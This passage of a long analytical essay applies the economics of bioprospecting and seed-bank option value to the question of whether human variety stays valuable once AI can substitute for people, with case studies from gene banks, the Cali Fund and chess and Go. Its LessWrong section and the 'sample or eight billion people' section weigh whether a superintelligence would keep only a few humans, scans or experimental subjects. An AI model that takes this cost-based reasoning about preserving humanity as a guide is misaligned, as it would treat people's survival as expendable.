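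Costello and Ward checked whether guided search explained the difference. They kept Rausser and Small's inputs but put the candidates in random order, and the value of a hectare in western Ecuador fell by only 4 percent, to $8,836. Even testing the least promising candidates first gave $8,455. The order mattered little because a candidate's value came mostly from the chance that it contained a drug no other candidate did, and that chance doesn't depend on when the candidate is tested.

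Most of the difference came from the inputs:

| Input | 1996 model | 2000 model | Effect on value per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant species in the search | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| How fast species increase with area (z) | 0.25 | 1 | × 4 |
| Searches per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing one species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |
| Discounting | 10 | 11 | × 1.1 |

Together these changes multiply the value by 344, from $21 to about $7,100. Letting some regions be more promising than others raises it to $8,836, and testing the best candidates first adds the remaining $341. The largest change came from leaving out every plant that grows outside 18 especially rich regions. Leaving them out makes each remaining species less redundant, but it isn't realistic, since a drug can come from a plant anywhere.

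The 1996 and 2000 papers did not justify their inputs in detail, so Costello and Ward collected estimates from published studies, databases and testing laboratories. The chance that a plant leads to a drug ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000, and the cost of a test from $4,000 to $18,000. Their average value for the richest region was $1.23 a hectare, and only the most favourable combination of inputs gave as much as $300. When they let species differ in their chance of yielding a drug and used prior knowledge to test the most promising first, the average rose to $14, a large percentage increase but from a very low base.

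In their model, plant diversity becomes valuable only after most species have gone extinct. If only 62,500 plant species survived, the average value of the richest land would rise to about $700 a hectare.

### When a substitute is available

The formula so far compares a species only with other species. Suppose instead that a company has another way to get the same drug, which costs k dollars on average and never runs out. As long as k is less than R, the company will get the drug whatever happens. The only reason to test a species first is to save money. The test costs c, and with probability p it saves k, so:

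value of a candidate with a substitute = pk − c

The formula no longer includes R, the value of a successful discovery. A cure for cancer might be worth ten times as much as a cure for baldness, but if the substitute can produce either at the same cost k, a candidate is worth the same in both searches.

Using the earlier numbers, a species with no rivals was worth $900. If the substitute costs $200 million per success, the species is worth $200 − $100 = $100. If the substitute costs $50 million, the species is worth $50 − $100 = −$50, so the company would lose money by testing it even if the owner gave it away. The company breaks even when k is $100 million, which is c ÷ p, the average cost of finding the drug by testing species. A species is worth testing only if this average cost is lower than the substitute's cost per success.

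Access to other species reduces the value of one more even further. If the company already had 10 million species and a substitute that cost $200 million, one more species would be worth $100 × (1 − p)^n, or about half a cent.

The same formula appears as a special case in Rausser and Small, where the substitute is an endless supply of unpromising species. Suppose such a species costs $100 to test and succeeds one time in a million, which makes k $100 million. A promising candidate that succeeds one time in 10,000 is worth $10,000 − $100, or $9,900. If better laboratories cut the cost of every test to $10, k falls to $10 million and the promising candidate is worth $990. Cheaper tests help the company but hurt the owner of a good candidate, because the company can search without that candidate for less money.

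This formula applies only if the substitute can eventually produce the drug. If it can't at any price, the first formula applies, so the species' value depends on R and its only competition is other species. Suppose the substitute costs $50 million when it works, but for one drug in a hundred it never works, and the company knows which. A species with no rivals is worth $900 in that one search and nothing in the other 99, an average of $9. The species is therefore worth much to its owner only if such drugs are common or extremely valuable.

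### Synthetic compounds and AI-designed drugs

In the 1990s, drug companies gained a possible substitute for natural products in combinatorial chemistry. Machines join chemical building blocks in many combinations to make thousands or even millions of compounds, and robots test them. Many large companies cut back or closed their natural-products programmes. By 1998, Issues in Science and Technology noted a general lack of business interest in bioprospecting.

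The early libraries contained huge numbers of compounds but led to few approved drugs. Many of the compounds were similar because chemists had made them with a limited set of easy reactions. Natural compounds tend to have more complicated shapes, and evolution has already selected many of them for their effects on living cells. A large collection may therefore have little variety, and variety doesn't guarantee that any of its compounds will work.

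Rausser and Small also doubted that combinatorial chemistry would make bioprospecting obsolete. There are far too many possible molecules to search at random, so chemists usually begin with a compound that has already shown some activity against a disease and vary it. If that first compound comes from a plant, the synthetic method adds to the plant's value. In this case k depends on the species, because the substitute starts from a compound found in the forest.

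Natural products continued to supply a substantial share of new drugs. Costello and Ward found estimates from the early 2000s ranging from 14 to 40 percent of approvals, typically about 25 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an average of 31 drugs a year between 1996 and 2003, so a quarter would be about eight a year. This share measures how useful natural products are as a group. It is consistent with the low value of one more species, because companies can keep finding drugs in the species and samples they already have.

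Companies now also use AI to design drug molecules, and some of these drugs have reached clinical trials. If AI designs a good molecule for less money, k falls and so does the value of an untested species. But AI can also help people search nature, for instance by predicting from a plant's genes which chemicals it makes. If AI cut k to a tenth but made each test of a species ten times as likely to succeed, pk would stay the same. The value of a species would rise slightly if AI also made the tests cheaper. So better AI doesn't necessarily make wild species worthless, though it does if design improves much faster than prospecting.

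### The Cali Fund

Researchers can increasingly download an organism's genetic data, called digital sequence information, from public databases instead of collecting the organism. A country that charges for access to its forests earns nothing from these downloads. At a United Nations conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments tried to fix this by creating the Cali Fund, which collects money from companies that use the data commercially. The fund opened on 25 February 2025, according to UNDP's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* (2025).

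The fund asks drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies for 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. Its designers suggested it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085 and the British company TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged $3,571.

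Governments discussed the fund again that month in Yerevan, Armenia. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme. The fund was still "nearly empty" when the talks ended, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). But the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists announcements of nearly $2 billion in other new biodiversity funding.

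The receipts are poor evidence of what genetic data is worth, because payment is voluntary and companies can use the data without paying. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Companies also worry about paying twice if national governments don't recognise the fund's certificates. The drug industry's international federation said the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how researchers use the data.

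The fund shows how little a source may earn once everyone can copy what it produced. The formulas give the most a buyer would pay for access. A buyer who already has free access may pay nothing, even where the formulas give a high value.

### From species to minds

The model can be applied to people by treating each person, with their own knowledge and way of approaching problems, as a species. A test is paying the person to work on a problem and checking the result. A hit is a discovery that someone will pay for and that nobody needs to make twice, such as a new drug or a way to make cheaper batteries. The n species already available are the other people working on the problem, and AI is the substitute.

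Suppose a researcher costs $50,000 a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of making a discovery worth $1 billion. If nobody else is looking for it, a year of the researcher's work is worth $1 million − $50,000, or $950,000, after pay. If 10,000 others are already looking, each with the same independent chance, one more researcher is worth only about $43. If there are no other researchers but an AI can make the discovery for $20 million, the researcher offers only a one in 1,000 chance of saving that $20 million. That is worth $20,000 − $50,000, or −$30,000, after pay, so nobody would hire the researcher to make the discovery, even though it is still worth $1 billion.

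The researcher breaks even when k is $50 million, the average cost of getting one such discovery from people. The researcher could accept lower pay, but c can't stay below the cost of subsistence for long. The cost of a discovery by AI has no such floor. If subsistence costs $15,000 a year, people with a one in 1,000 chance can't make a living from this search once k is below $15 million.

An unusually promising researcher, with a one in 100 chance, would be worth $200,000 − $50,000, or $150,000, even with the AI at $20 million. This is the human equivalent of an information rent, and it depends on employers recognising the promise in advance. It would support some exceptional people but not the population as a whole. Their premium would also shrink as AI got cheaper, just as cheaper tests reduced the value of the promising species.

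The comparison between people and species is imperfect, and some of the differences favour people. The model assumes that each chance of success is independent of the others, but researchers read the same papers and attend the same universities, so they tend to fail at the same problems. Ten thousand similar researchers would therefore leave more unexplored than the formula suggests, and a newcomer who thought differently could be worth much more than $43. The model supports this part of the diversity argument best. But the newcomer has to differ from the AI as well as from other people. If the AI can make the same discovery for $20 million, the newcomer is worth at most pk − c, however much they differ from their colleagues.

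People can also learn, whereas a plant's chemistry is more or less fixed. If AI tools made the researcher ten times as likely to succeed while k fell to a tenth of its earlier value, the researcher's value would not change. But p should include only what the person adds. If the tools would have made most of those discoveries without anyone's help, the employer would pay for the tools and not hire the person.

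In the model, researchers test each species alone, but people may combine their ideas. Combination increases the value of the group more reliably than the value of the next member. Adding one person to a group of 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs, but the group already contains about 50 million. The more often pairs succeed, the more likely it is that an existing pair has already made a discovery that a new pair would make.

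A second success is still worth having in some kinds of work. Readers want more than one good novel, and a second drug for a disease can help patients who don't respond to the first. Rausser and Small note that models in which discoveries vary in quality give somewhat higher values for an extra species, though not high enough to change the conclusion. The effect could be larger for people, since much of what they produce is for audiences who want something new. A cheap substitute would still limit the price of their work unless the audience cared that a person had made it.

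The number of problems also matters. The value of a species rose from $90 to $9,400 because companies would use it in many searches. A richer economy might have many more problems worth solving, and doubling the number of searches would double the value of a useful searcher. This helps only people who are worth more than they cost in at least some of the searches. A person also needs food and rent between searches, whereas a species in a protected forest needs no wage, and a company can keep a dried sample for very little.

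The exception for drugs that the substitute can't make also applies to people. If a discovery depends on something that no AI can obtain at any price, its full value R counts again, and people compete only with one another for it. Early synthetic libraries left many such gaps because chemists could make only certain kinds of molecule, but AGI would by definition leave far fewer. A defender of the diversity argument would have to identify discoveries that an AI could recognise as valuable but not make, perhaps because they depend on how something feels to a person living a particular life. Even then, an AI might get what it needed by asking a few people, and it would pay one more only if their answers were not enough.

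## Seed banks: keeping variety in storage

A buyer who wants variety still has to decide how to keep it. Plant breeders have long had to choose between keeping an old crop variety as frozen seed and growing it in farmers' fields. Freezing is much cheaper. If freezing also preserves most of what is useful, a buyer of human variety might look for a similar way to store it and pay very few living people.

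### Option value over two years

Option value comes from being able to wait for information before deciding. Suppose a seed company owns an old barley variety that nobody plants any more, and a new disease has a 5 percent chance of arriving next year. Breeding the old variety's resistance into modern barley would cost $20,000. The resistance would be worth $100,000 if the disease came and nothing otherwise. Breeding now would lose $15,000 on average, because 5 percent of $100,000 is only $5,000. If the company keeps the seed and breeds only if the disease arrives, it has a 5 percent chance of gaining $80,000, which is worth $4,000 on average.

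So the company should pay up to $4,000 to keep a variety that it shouldn't use today. Any storage method will do if the seed can still grow next year. A freezer that costs a few dollars is worth it, but growing the variety in a field is not if the company gives up $5,000 of income from a better crop. Even if the frozen seed had only an 80 percent chance of surviving, it would be worth $3,200.

A substitute lowers option value too. If the company could get the same resistance elsewhere for $25,000, the old seed would save it only $5,000 when the disease came, and keeping the seed would be worth $250.

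### What gene banks hold and what they cost

About 1,750 gene banks hold more than 7.4 million plant samples, nearly 45 percent of them cereals, according to *Enhanced Seed Viability Correlates with Husk Adhesion in Barley (Hordeum vulgare L.)*. A sample is usually a packet of seed from one variety or one place. *Advancing the Conservation and Utilization of Barley Genetic Resources* explains that staff dry barley seed to 3–7 percent moisture and store it at about −18°C.

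In *Costing the Ex Situ Conservation of Genetic Resources*, Pardey, Koo and colleagues (1999) calculated the cost of storing seed at CIMMYT, a maize and wheat research centre in Mexico whose gene bank held about 123,000 wheat samples and 17,000 maize samples. Keeping a sample for one more year cost $0.27 for wheat and $2.05 for maize. If the seed failed a germination test and staff had to regrow it, that year's cost rose to $3.94 for wheat and $145.76 for maize. Maize plants readily cross with one another, so regrowing a sample without changing it takes a lot of labour. At an interest rate of 4 percent, with regrowing every 50 years, the cost of storing a sample forever was equivalent to a single payment of $9.51 for wheat or $82.21 for maize.

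Many samples go unused for years, and gene banks usually justify keeping them by their option value. That value is very hard to measure, but Pardey and colleagues point out that a precise measurement is unnecessary if even a low estimate exceeds the cost, as it may well do at $10 a sample. A low estimate doesn't justify keeping duplicates, though. When a maize sample needs regrowing, the gene bank could spend about $140 checking whether it had another copy and still save money by discarding the duplicate.

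Storage also depends on people. Labour made up about 60 percent of the gene bank's annual costs, and Pardey and colleagues liken running a gene bank to keeping animals in a zoo rather than books in a library. *Saving seeds* (Koo, Pardey and Wright, 2004) examines the economics of gene banks across the CGIAR, the international network of farm research centres that includes CIMMYT.

### Rice disease and the Syrian war

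Stored seed has rescued a major crop. In the 1970s a virus called grassy stunt damaged rice in South and Southeast Asia. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines tested thousands of stored samples and found strong resistance in only one, a wild rice from India. They needed only a few of its seeds to cross it with modern rice, and farmers later planted resistant varieties on millions of hectares.

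Barley breeders are looking for resistance to scald, a fungal leaf disease. *Assessment and modeling using machine learning of resistance to scald* cites a test of Turkish barley in which only one of 198 landraces, or traditional farmers' varieties, resisted all six strains of the fungus, compared with 27 of 104 wild barley samples. A breeder who had only the landraces would badly need the resistant one, but a breeder who also had the wild barley could probably manage without it.

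The war in Syria was the largest test of seed storage. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had a gene bank outside Aleppo with 141,052 samples, including barley, wheat, chickpeas and lentils. From 2008 it sent copies to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. After most of its staff left in 2012, the rest shipped another 14,363 samples. Only 1,657 samples had no copy elsewhere, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020). ICARDA later reported that the seeds in Aleppo had also stayed safe, but nobody could regrow them or send them to breeders.

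ICARDA therefore moved the work to Lebanon and Morocco. It withdrew 38,073 samples from Svalbard in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019. According to its *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault*, the Crop Trust, which funds gene banks, had contributed just over $75,000 towards shipping by the second withdrawal. That is less than a dollar for each sample returned by then.

Regrowing the collection has taken far longer. Staff have grown more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016, and in 2020 the Crop Trust expected the work to last until at least 2030. The vault preserved the variety well, but rebuilding a working collection has required fields, money and people who know how to grow each crop.

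### What frozen seed misses

Defenders of growing old varieties on farms argue that frozen seed stops evolving. *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture* describes old collections as "frozen snapshots" that may no longer suit the places they came from. Stored seed also doesn't preserve its growers' knowledge. For example, farmers in Niger pick the best spikes of pearl millet after each harvest to sow the next year, and a breeder can't learn from the seed alone what those farmers look for.

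In *Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel* (2011), Vigouroux, Mariac and colleagues measured how much a crop changes when farmers keep growing it. They grew millet seed collected from 79 villages in Niger in 1976 alongside seed collected there in 2003, after decades of drought. Among the same varieties from the same villages, the 2003 plants flowered a little over a day earlier. A gene variant linked to early flowering had risen in frequency from 9.9 to 18.3 percent. The crop had adapted while its overall genetic diversity stayed almost the same. But the change was small for 27 years, and 87 percent of the 1976 seed still germinated, so a breeder could have started from the frozen collection.

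The advantage of farms over gene banks is clearer for rice in southwest China. *Influence of ethnic traditional cultures on genetic diversity of rice landraces* compared 24 landraces growing on farms in 2014 with gene bank samples of the same landraces from 1980. Average diversity was 12 to 30 percent higher on the farms, depending on the measure. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, if collectors in 1980 took too few seeds to capture all the variety in the fields.

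Living crops can also lose variety, sometimes quickly. In 1929 researchers at Davis, California, crossed 28 barley varieties from around the world and sowed the mixed offspring. Each year they harvested the plants together and resowed some of the seed, leaving the plants to compete. In *Natural selection drives emergent genetic homogeneity in a century-scale experiment with barley*, Landis, Guercio and colleagues report that they could no longer detect 78 percent of the original gene variants by the 58th generation. One lineage had grown from about 0.5 percent of sampled plants in the 18th generation to more than half.

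Some of the missing variety may only have become too rare to detect. *Rare today, relevant tomorrow* reports that when Jill Marzolino planted the same population in Bozeman, which has a different climate, types that had been extremely rare at Davis multiplied. Barley fertilises itself about 98 percent of the time, so when a lineage dies out, its genes mostly die with it. Millet plants cross freely, which probably helped Niger's crop adapt while staying varied.

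Gene banks sometimes preserve genes that disappear from crops on farms. *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature* describes Moroccan barley, stored since 1985, that still had rare genes for resistance to mildew, a fungal disease, after the same barley had lost them in the fields. But stored seed can die, and staff can mix up samples when they regrow them. Dreiseitl and Zavřelová (2018), in *Identification of barley powdery mildew resistances in gene bank accessions*, consider doubt about whether samples are correctly labeled to be gene banks' most serious problem. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug collected 4,000 to 5,000 samples of Mexican wheat in the 1940s and 1950s, then lost the collection because he had nowhere suitable to store it, though he had already sent representative samples of each type to the United States.

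Freezers preserve old variety cheaply, while farms adapt it to new conditions and sometimes lose part of it. Breeders have good reason to use both, but they don't need every farmer to grow old varieties. The Davis experiment, for example, used 5,000 to 20,000 seeds a year.

### Storing human variety

The human equivalent of a gene bank could hold records of people, a small living population or, if anyone learns how to make them, simulated minds. Records are the cheapest option. Fifty million electronic books of 20 megabytes each would fit on fifty large hard drives, for about the price of a car. But books leave out most of what people know how to do, and readers can't get answers from them to questions the authors never considered. Digital records in gene banks are limited in a similar way. The Julius Kühn Institute reports that researchers have analysed the DNA of more than 22,000 barley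 samples. This data can help breeders choose a sample, but they still need the seed.

A small population would preserve more. Suppose one person in 100,000 has some unusual way of thinking. As in the search through species, the chance that nobody in a random sample of n people has it is (1 − 1/100,000)^n. That chance is about 37 percent for 100,000 people and about 1 in 22,000 for a million, so a random million, or one person in 8,000, would almost certainly include someone who thinks that way. The sample would almost certainly miss a way of thinking unique to one person, unless somebody recognised its value and chose that person deliberately, as Borlaug chose an example of each type of wheat.

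The estimate treats ways of thinking as belonging to individuals, but some belong to groups. A random sample of a million people might include a few speakers of a rare language who lived too far apart to speak it with each other. To preserve the language, a buyer would have to keep a community together, and keeping many such communities would take more people than the formula implies.

The best argument for a larger living population is that people keep producing new variety. A record made in 2026 cannot contain anyone's response to an invention, a law or a style of music that first appears in 2040. People also adapt within months, whereas Niger's millet took decades to flower a day or two earlier. But the living barley at Davis became uniform because all of it faced the same conditions. People who live in similar surroundings and compete for the same rewards might also become more alike.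 Keeping them varied would require different circumstances, which jobs do not necessarily provide, and jobs could make people less varied if every employer wanted the same skills.

Simulated minds would weaken this argument, since they could also respond to new conditions. Nobody can yet simulate a person's mind accurately, but if doing so cost less than a living person's food and housing, a buyer who wanted only new human ideas would have little reason to pay living people for them.

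### Would a superintelligence keep people to study?

*Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked for examples of the claim that AIs would need humans. It set aside the argument that AIs would gain from trading with people and asked for arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something irreplaceable.

One reader suggested that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve people to study them. Even an AI that cared only about making gold atoms might worry about meeting hostile aliens in space. It would study its own origins to guess what aliens could be like, and the species that built it would be an important clue.

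Other readers doubted that this would protect many people for long. One replied that the more resources an AI put into modelling aliens, the fewer insights it would get from each additional unit. Another thought that a single generation of humans would supply more than enough data. The first reader disagreed, estimating that the clue could stay useful for billions of years. But a further reply pointed out that an AI would keep studying people only if it had no better use for the resources. It might learn more from other AIs, which could be more varied than humans, or from raising a few humans and experimenting on them. An interest in studying people also would not protect their quality of life.

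One commenter noted that storing much of humanity, or at least detailed scans, seems to require few resources compared with those of the solar system. This doesn't settle whether an AI would keep people only in storage, because an AI with those resources could also support a living population, though it would still need a reason to prefer living people to scans.

Another commenter passed on a possible reason from an interview with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge said that if all machines disappeared, people would eventually build advanced AI again, so keeping people is a kind of backup. A living population has an advantage over an archive because people can start rebuilding without help, while the seeds in Svalbard need someone to plant them. The backup might also need to be large, because making computer chips takes thousands of specialised firms. A population big enough to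 preserve human genes could be far too small to rebuild modern industry. But an AI could instead keep spare machines in several distant places, and would then need people only as a backup against disasters that destroyed all the machines.

### A sample or eight billion people

Option value can justify keeping some people alive purely for their variety, but keeping everyone alive for that reason is much harder to justify. At the subsistence cost given earlier, $15,000 per person per year, supporting a million people would cost $15 billion a year, and supporting eight billion would cost $120 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces now.

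Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a crisis that only living people can solve, and that solving it is worth $10 trillion. If a million people would succeed 90 percent of the time, keeping them is worth $90 billion a year, six times the cost of their upkeep. If eight billion people would succeed 99 percent of the time, the rest of humanity adds only $9 billion a year. Solving the crisis would have to be worth about 13,000 times as much to cover the upkeep of those additional people. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any problem that a large sample of people could usually solve.

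A buyer who didn't yet know how much variety a million people would preserve should pay to keep more people than the calculation suggests. A population can shrink within a few decades through low birth rates, but it takes generations to grow back, and lost languages and customs may never return. The case for keeping extra people would weaken as the buyer learned more.

People also don't need jobs to have option value. Electricity companies pay some power stations to stand ready in case demand rises, and a buyer of human variety could likewise pay people a retainer. The buyer might also pay for some work, because skills fade without practice, just as stored seed has to be regrown. But it would only need to pay for enough practice to keep those skills usable, and only for the people in its sample.

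## Chess and Go after machines surpassed people

Board games have had a cheap substitute for human thinking longer than almost any other field. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in March 2016. A laptop now plays either game better than any person. If people find things that machines miss, a person with a machine should still beat the machine alone, as was true in chess for some years.

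### People and engines as partners

In freestyle chess, teams can use any mixture of people and engines (chess-playing programs). ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with special chess hardware and 16 and 32 processors, went out of the online 2005 PAL/CSS tournament before the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that one unaided machine got further, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, far below master level, yet they beat teams of strong grandmasters. They can hardly have found better moves than the engines, so they probably helped by deciding which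 positions the computers should examine and which computer to trust when they disagreed.

By 2007 an unaided machine could finish ahead of most human-led teams in freestyle chess tournaments, but not the best ones. In April 2006 a team that relied on Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In the third, three copies of the engine Rybka playing without people reached the tie-breaks, but none qualified for the final, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported. In the sixth, in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final. The winners were Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, and his wife Iweta, an expert on the French Defence, according to Nickel's *Rajlich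 wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

Correspondence chess suggests that people now add little to engines, though nobody can date the change exactly. Players have days for each move and can usually consult engines, so a serious game is between two human-engine pairs. If the people still added much, the best of them would win often, as they used to. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. In 1996, when the engines on sale were still too weak to affect play much, its author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses. More recently, KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes a tournament of almost four years in which seven players met one another twice, and the usual tie-breaks,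 starting with the number of wins, were not enough to settle the order.

One close tournament proves little, and strong players often draw even without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 percent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25 percent of Magnus Carlsen's slow games in five championship matches. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a human partner may add nothing partly because engine play is already close to perfect. Science is probably nowhere near its limit, so a human partner could stay useful there for longer.

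### Ten players in one program

People can still solve some chess positions that engines get wrong. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected such positions and asked whether a varied team of programs could solve them. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program checks the moves by simulating many continuations.

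One set contained 53 puzzles, some of them by the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic. AlphaZero solved only 4 percent of the set, even with a million simulations per position. The researchers then let it start practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96 percent. The puzzles had been hard because AlphaZero's own games never led to anything like them. Practice on some of the puzzles also helped it solve similar ones, but helped much less with a different type.

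After machines surpassed them, people still contributed by composing positions that engines misjudge. But once an engine has such a position, it can practise on it without human help, so each position is useful only once, like the yew tree that led chemists to taxol.

To produce variety without people, Zahavy and colleagues trained ten players inside one neural network. The network receives the player's number as an extra input, so the ten can choose different moves in the same position. Nine of them learn from a mixed reward:

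reward = λ × result + (1 − λ) × difference

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much winning counts. The tenth player, player 0, learns only from results.

The program measures the difference between players by recording where each one's pieces usually stand and finding the teammate with the most similar habits. A move earns a bonus if it leads to positions that the player reaches more often than this teammate does. The program multiplies the bonus by 1 − (d/t)³, where d is the distance between the two players' habits and t is a target distance. The multiplier is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and −7 at twice the target, where it pushes the players back together. Without this limit, a player could earn the bonus by playing strange, bad chess.

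The players developed different styles. One castled early, another castled late and occasionally on the queen's side, and a third preferred to develop its bishop behind an advanced knight's pawn. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves when each player ran 400 simulations, but only 1.65 when each ran 100,000. Deeper search may make strong players agree, or the variety may have been tuned to the 400 simulations used in training.

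A team also has to choose among its members' answers. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a rule in which every player searches the position and estimates the likely result. The program discards players whose estimates fall more than a set margin below the highest, then picks the least optimistic of the rest, because the highest estimate is often too high. If three players estimate 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40 and the margin is 0.05, the program follows the second player.

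With 100 million simulations per position, the team solved about 9 percent more puzzles than player 0 on a set of 200 that enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines. Gains on two larger sets were below 2 percent, and there was no reliable gain on the two smallest sets. The team would have done better with a better rule for choosing among its members' answers, since the program often chose one member's answer when another member had the right one.

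Ten searches will naturally find more than a single search will. Zahavy and colleagues therefore separated variety from effort by comparing several different players, each searching a position once, with player 0 searching it the same number of times. The different players solved more puzzles across the team sizes and search lengths tested.

The players also played ordinary AlphaZero in fast games from 74 opening positions, taking both sides of each. Player 0 scored 54.25 percent, equivalent to a lead of 30 points on the Elo rating scale. Choosing a player to suit each opening raised the score to 57.18 percent, or a lead of 50 points. Player 0 was the strongest overall but wasn't the best in any single opening. The choice was based on results from other games with the same opening, so the team needed a record of what each member was good at.

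The team of ten AI players is a direct test of whether machines can supply their own variety, and in chess they can supply some. Training all ten took no more games than training one AlphaZero, though running all ten takes more computation than running one. The whole team still failed to solve many puzzles, and people had decided what counted as a difference. Bad variety is also easy to reject in chess because every game ends with a result.

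### What players learned from the machines

Engines have also given people new ideas. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own best move. By this measure, the quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

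The study measured novelty by how early a game departed from every earlier game on record. This departure normally comes later in the game as records accumulate, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. New moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

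Memorising the machine's moves cannot fully explain the improvement. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 percent. It rose for moves 21 to 50 too, where players had no memorised answer to repeat because 99 percent of opening sequences are new by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment which suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Korean Army players without access to them did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

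The change looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Players have used 256 different pairs of moves, but a few are so common that the variety is equivalent to about 11 equally popular pairs. Variety was at its lowest in 2012 and rose moderately when the programs arrived, but it stayed below the levels of the 1960s and 1970s. The mix of openings changed quickly in 2018 and then settled.

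No new families of openings appeared. Programs that taught themselves Go settled on many of the openings people already used, so they had less to add here than players expected. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match an algorithm's. Learning from the programs made human play more varied by introducing good moves players had neglected, but players who all learn from the same programs may also become more alike.

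Beheim's data also suggest that having more people doesn't necessarily produce more variety. Since the war, openings were most varied in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and the years with the most players had the least variety. Over the same period, the players' network changed from many small groups to a few large ones. A smaller population split into separate communities may therefore explore more than a larger one in which everybody copies the same successes.

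In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas found only in AlphaZero. They looked in its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plan it chose from plans it considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it improved a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They turned the remaining patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

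Before studying AlphaZero's solutions, the four grandmasters chose its move in 13 of 52 puzzles. Afterwards they chose it in 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same ideas, and all four improved. In one line of play, AlphaZero gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces and only a long-term advantage, which goes against what chess players normally learn. But with four people and no comparison group, part of the improvement could reflect easier puzzles or a new readiness to look for odd moves.

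People can therefore become more varied by learning from a machine that plays better than they do. But the diversity argument requires ideas to pass from people to the machine, with people finding things that its owner would pay for.

### Why audiences still pay

Hardly anyone needs a grandmaster to find a good move any more, yet professional players still earn money. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Magnus Carlsen won the chess title at the 2026 Esports World Cup (GamesBeat, *Unbeatable Magnus Carlsen takes chess prize at Esports World Cup*, 2026). He also won that year's Freestyle world championship, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order and engines are not allowed (International Chess Federation, FIDE, 2026). At least 10,000 people watched the 2025 Women's World Cup final, during which FIDE (2025) polled that many viewers on who would win. All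 of them could have watched stronger chess between two free engines.

The audience was watching a contest between people. In the Freestyle final, Carlsen won the third game from a lost position, and his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, missed late chances to recover in the fourth. Two engines would have made fewer mistakes and provided less drama. Organisers ban engines during such games. A player who secretly uses one plays better chess but ruins the event, because the audience is paying for moves that a person found unaided.

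Discovering new ideas still has some value in competition between people. Zahavy and colleagues quote Carlsen as saying that preparation is now about finding ideas that engines miss, or miss in a brief search, to surprise an opponent. Such ideas are valuable because the opponent has to answer them without a computer. Prize money can pay for this exploration, but only because audiences want to see people play one another.

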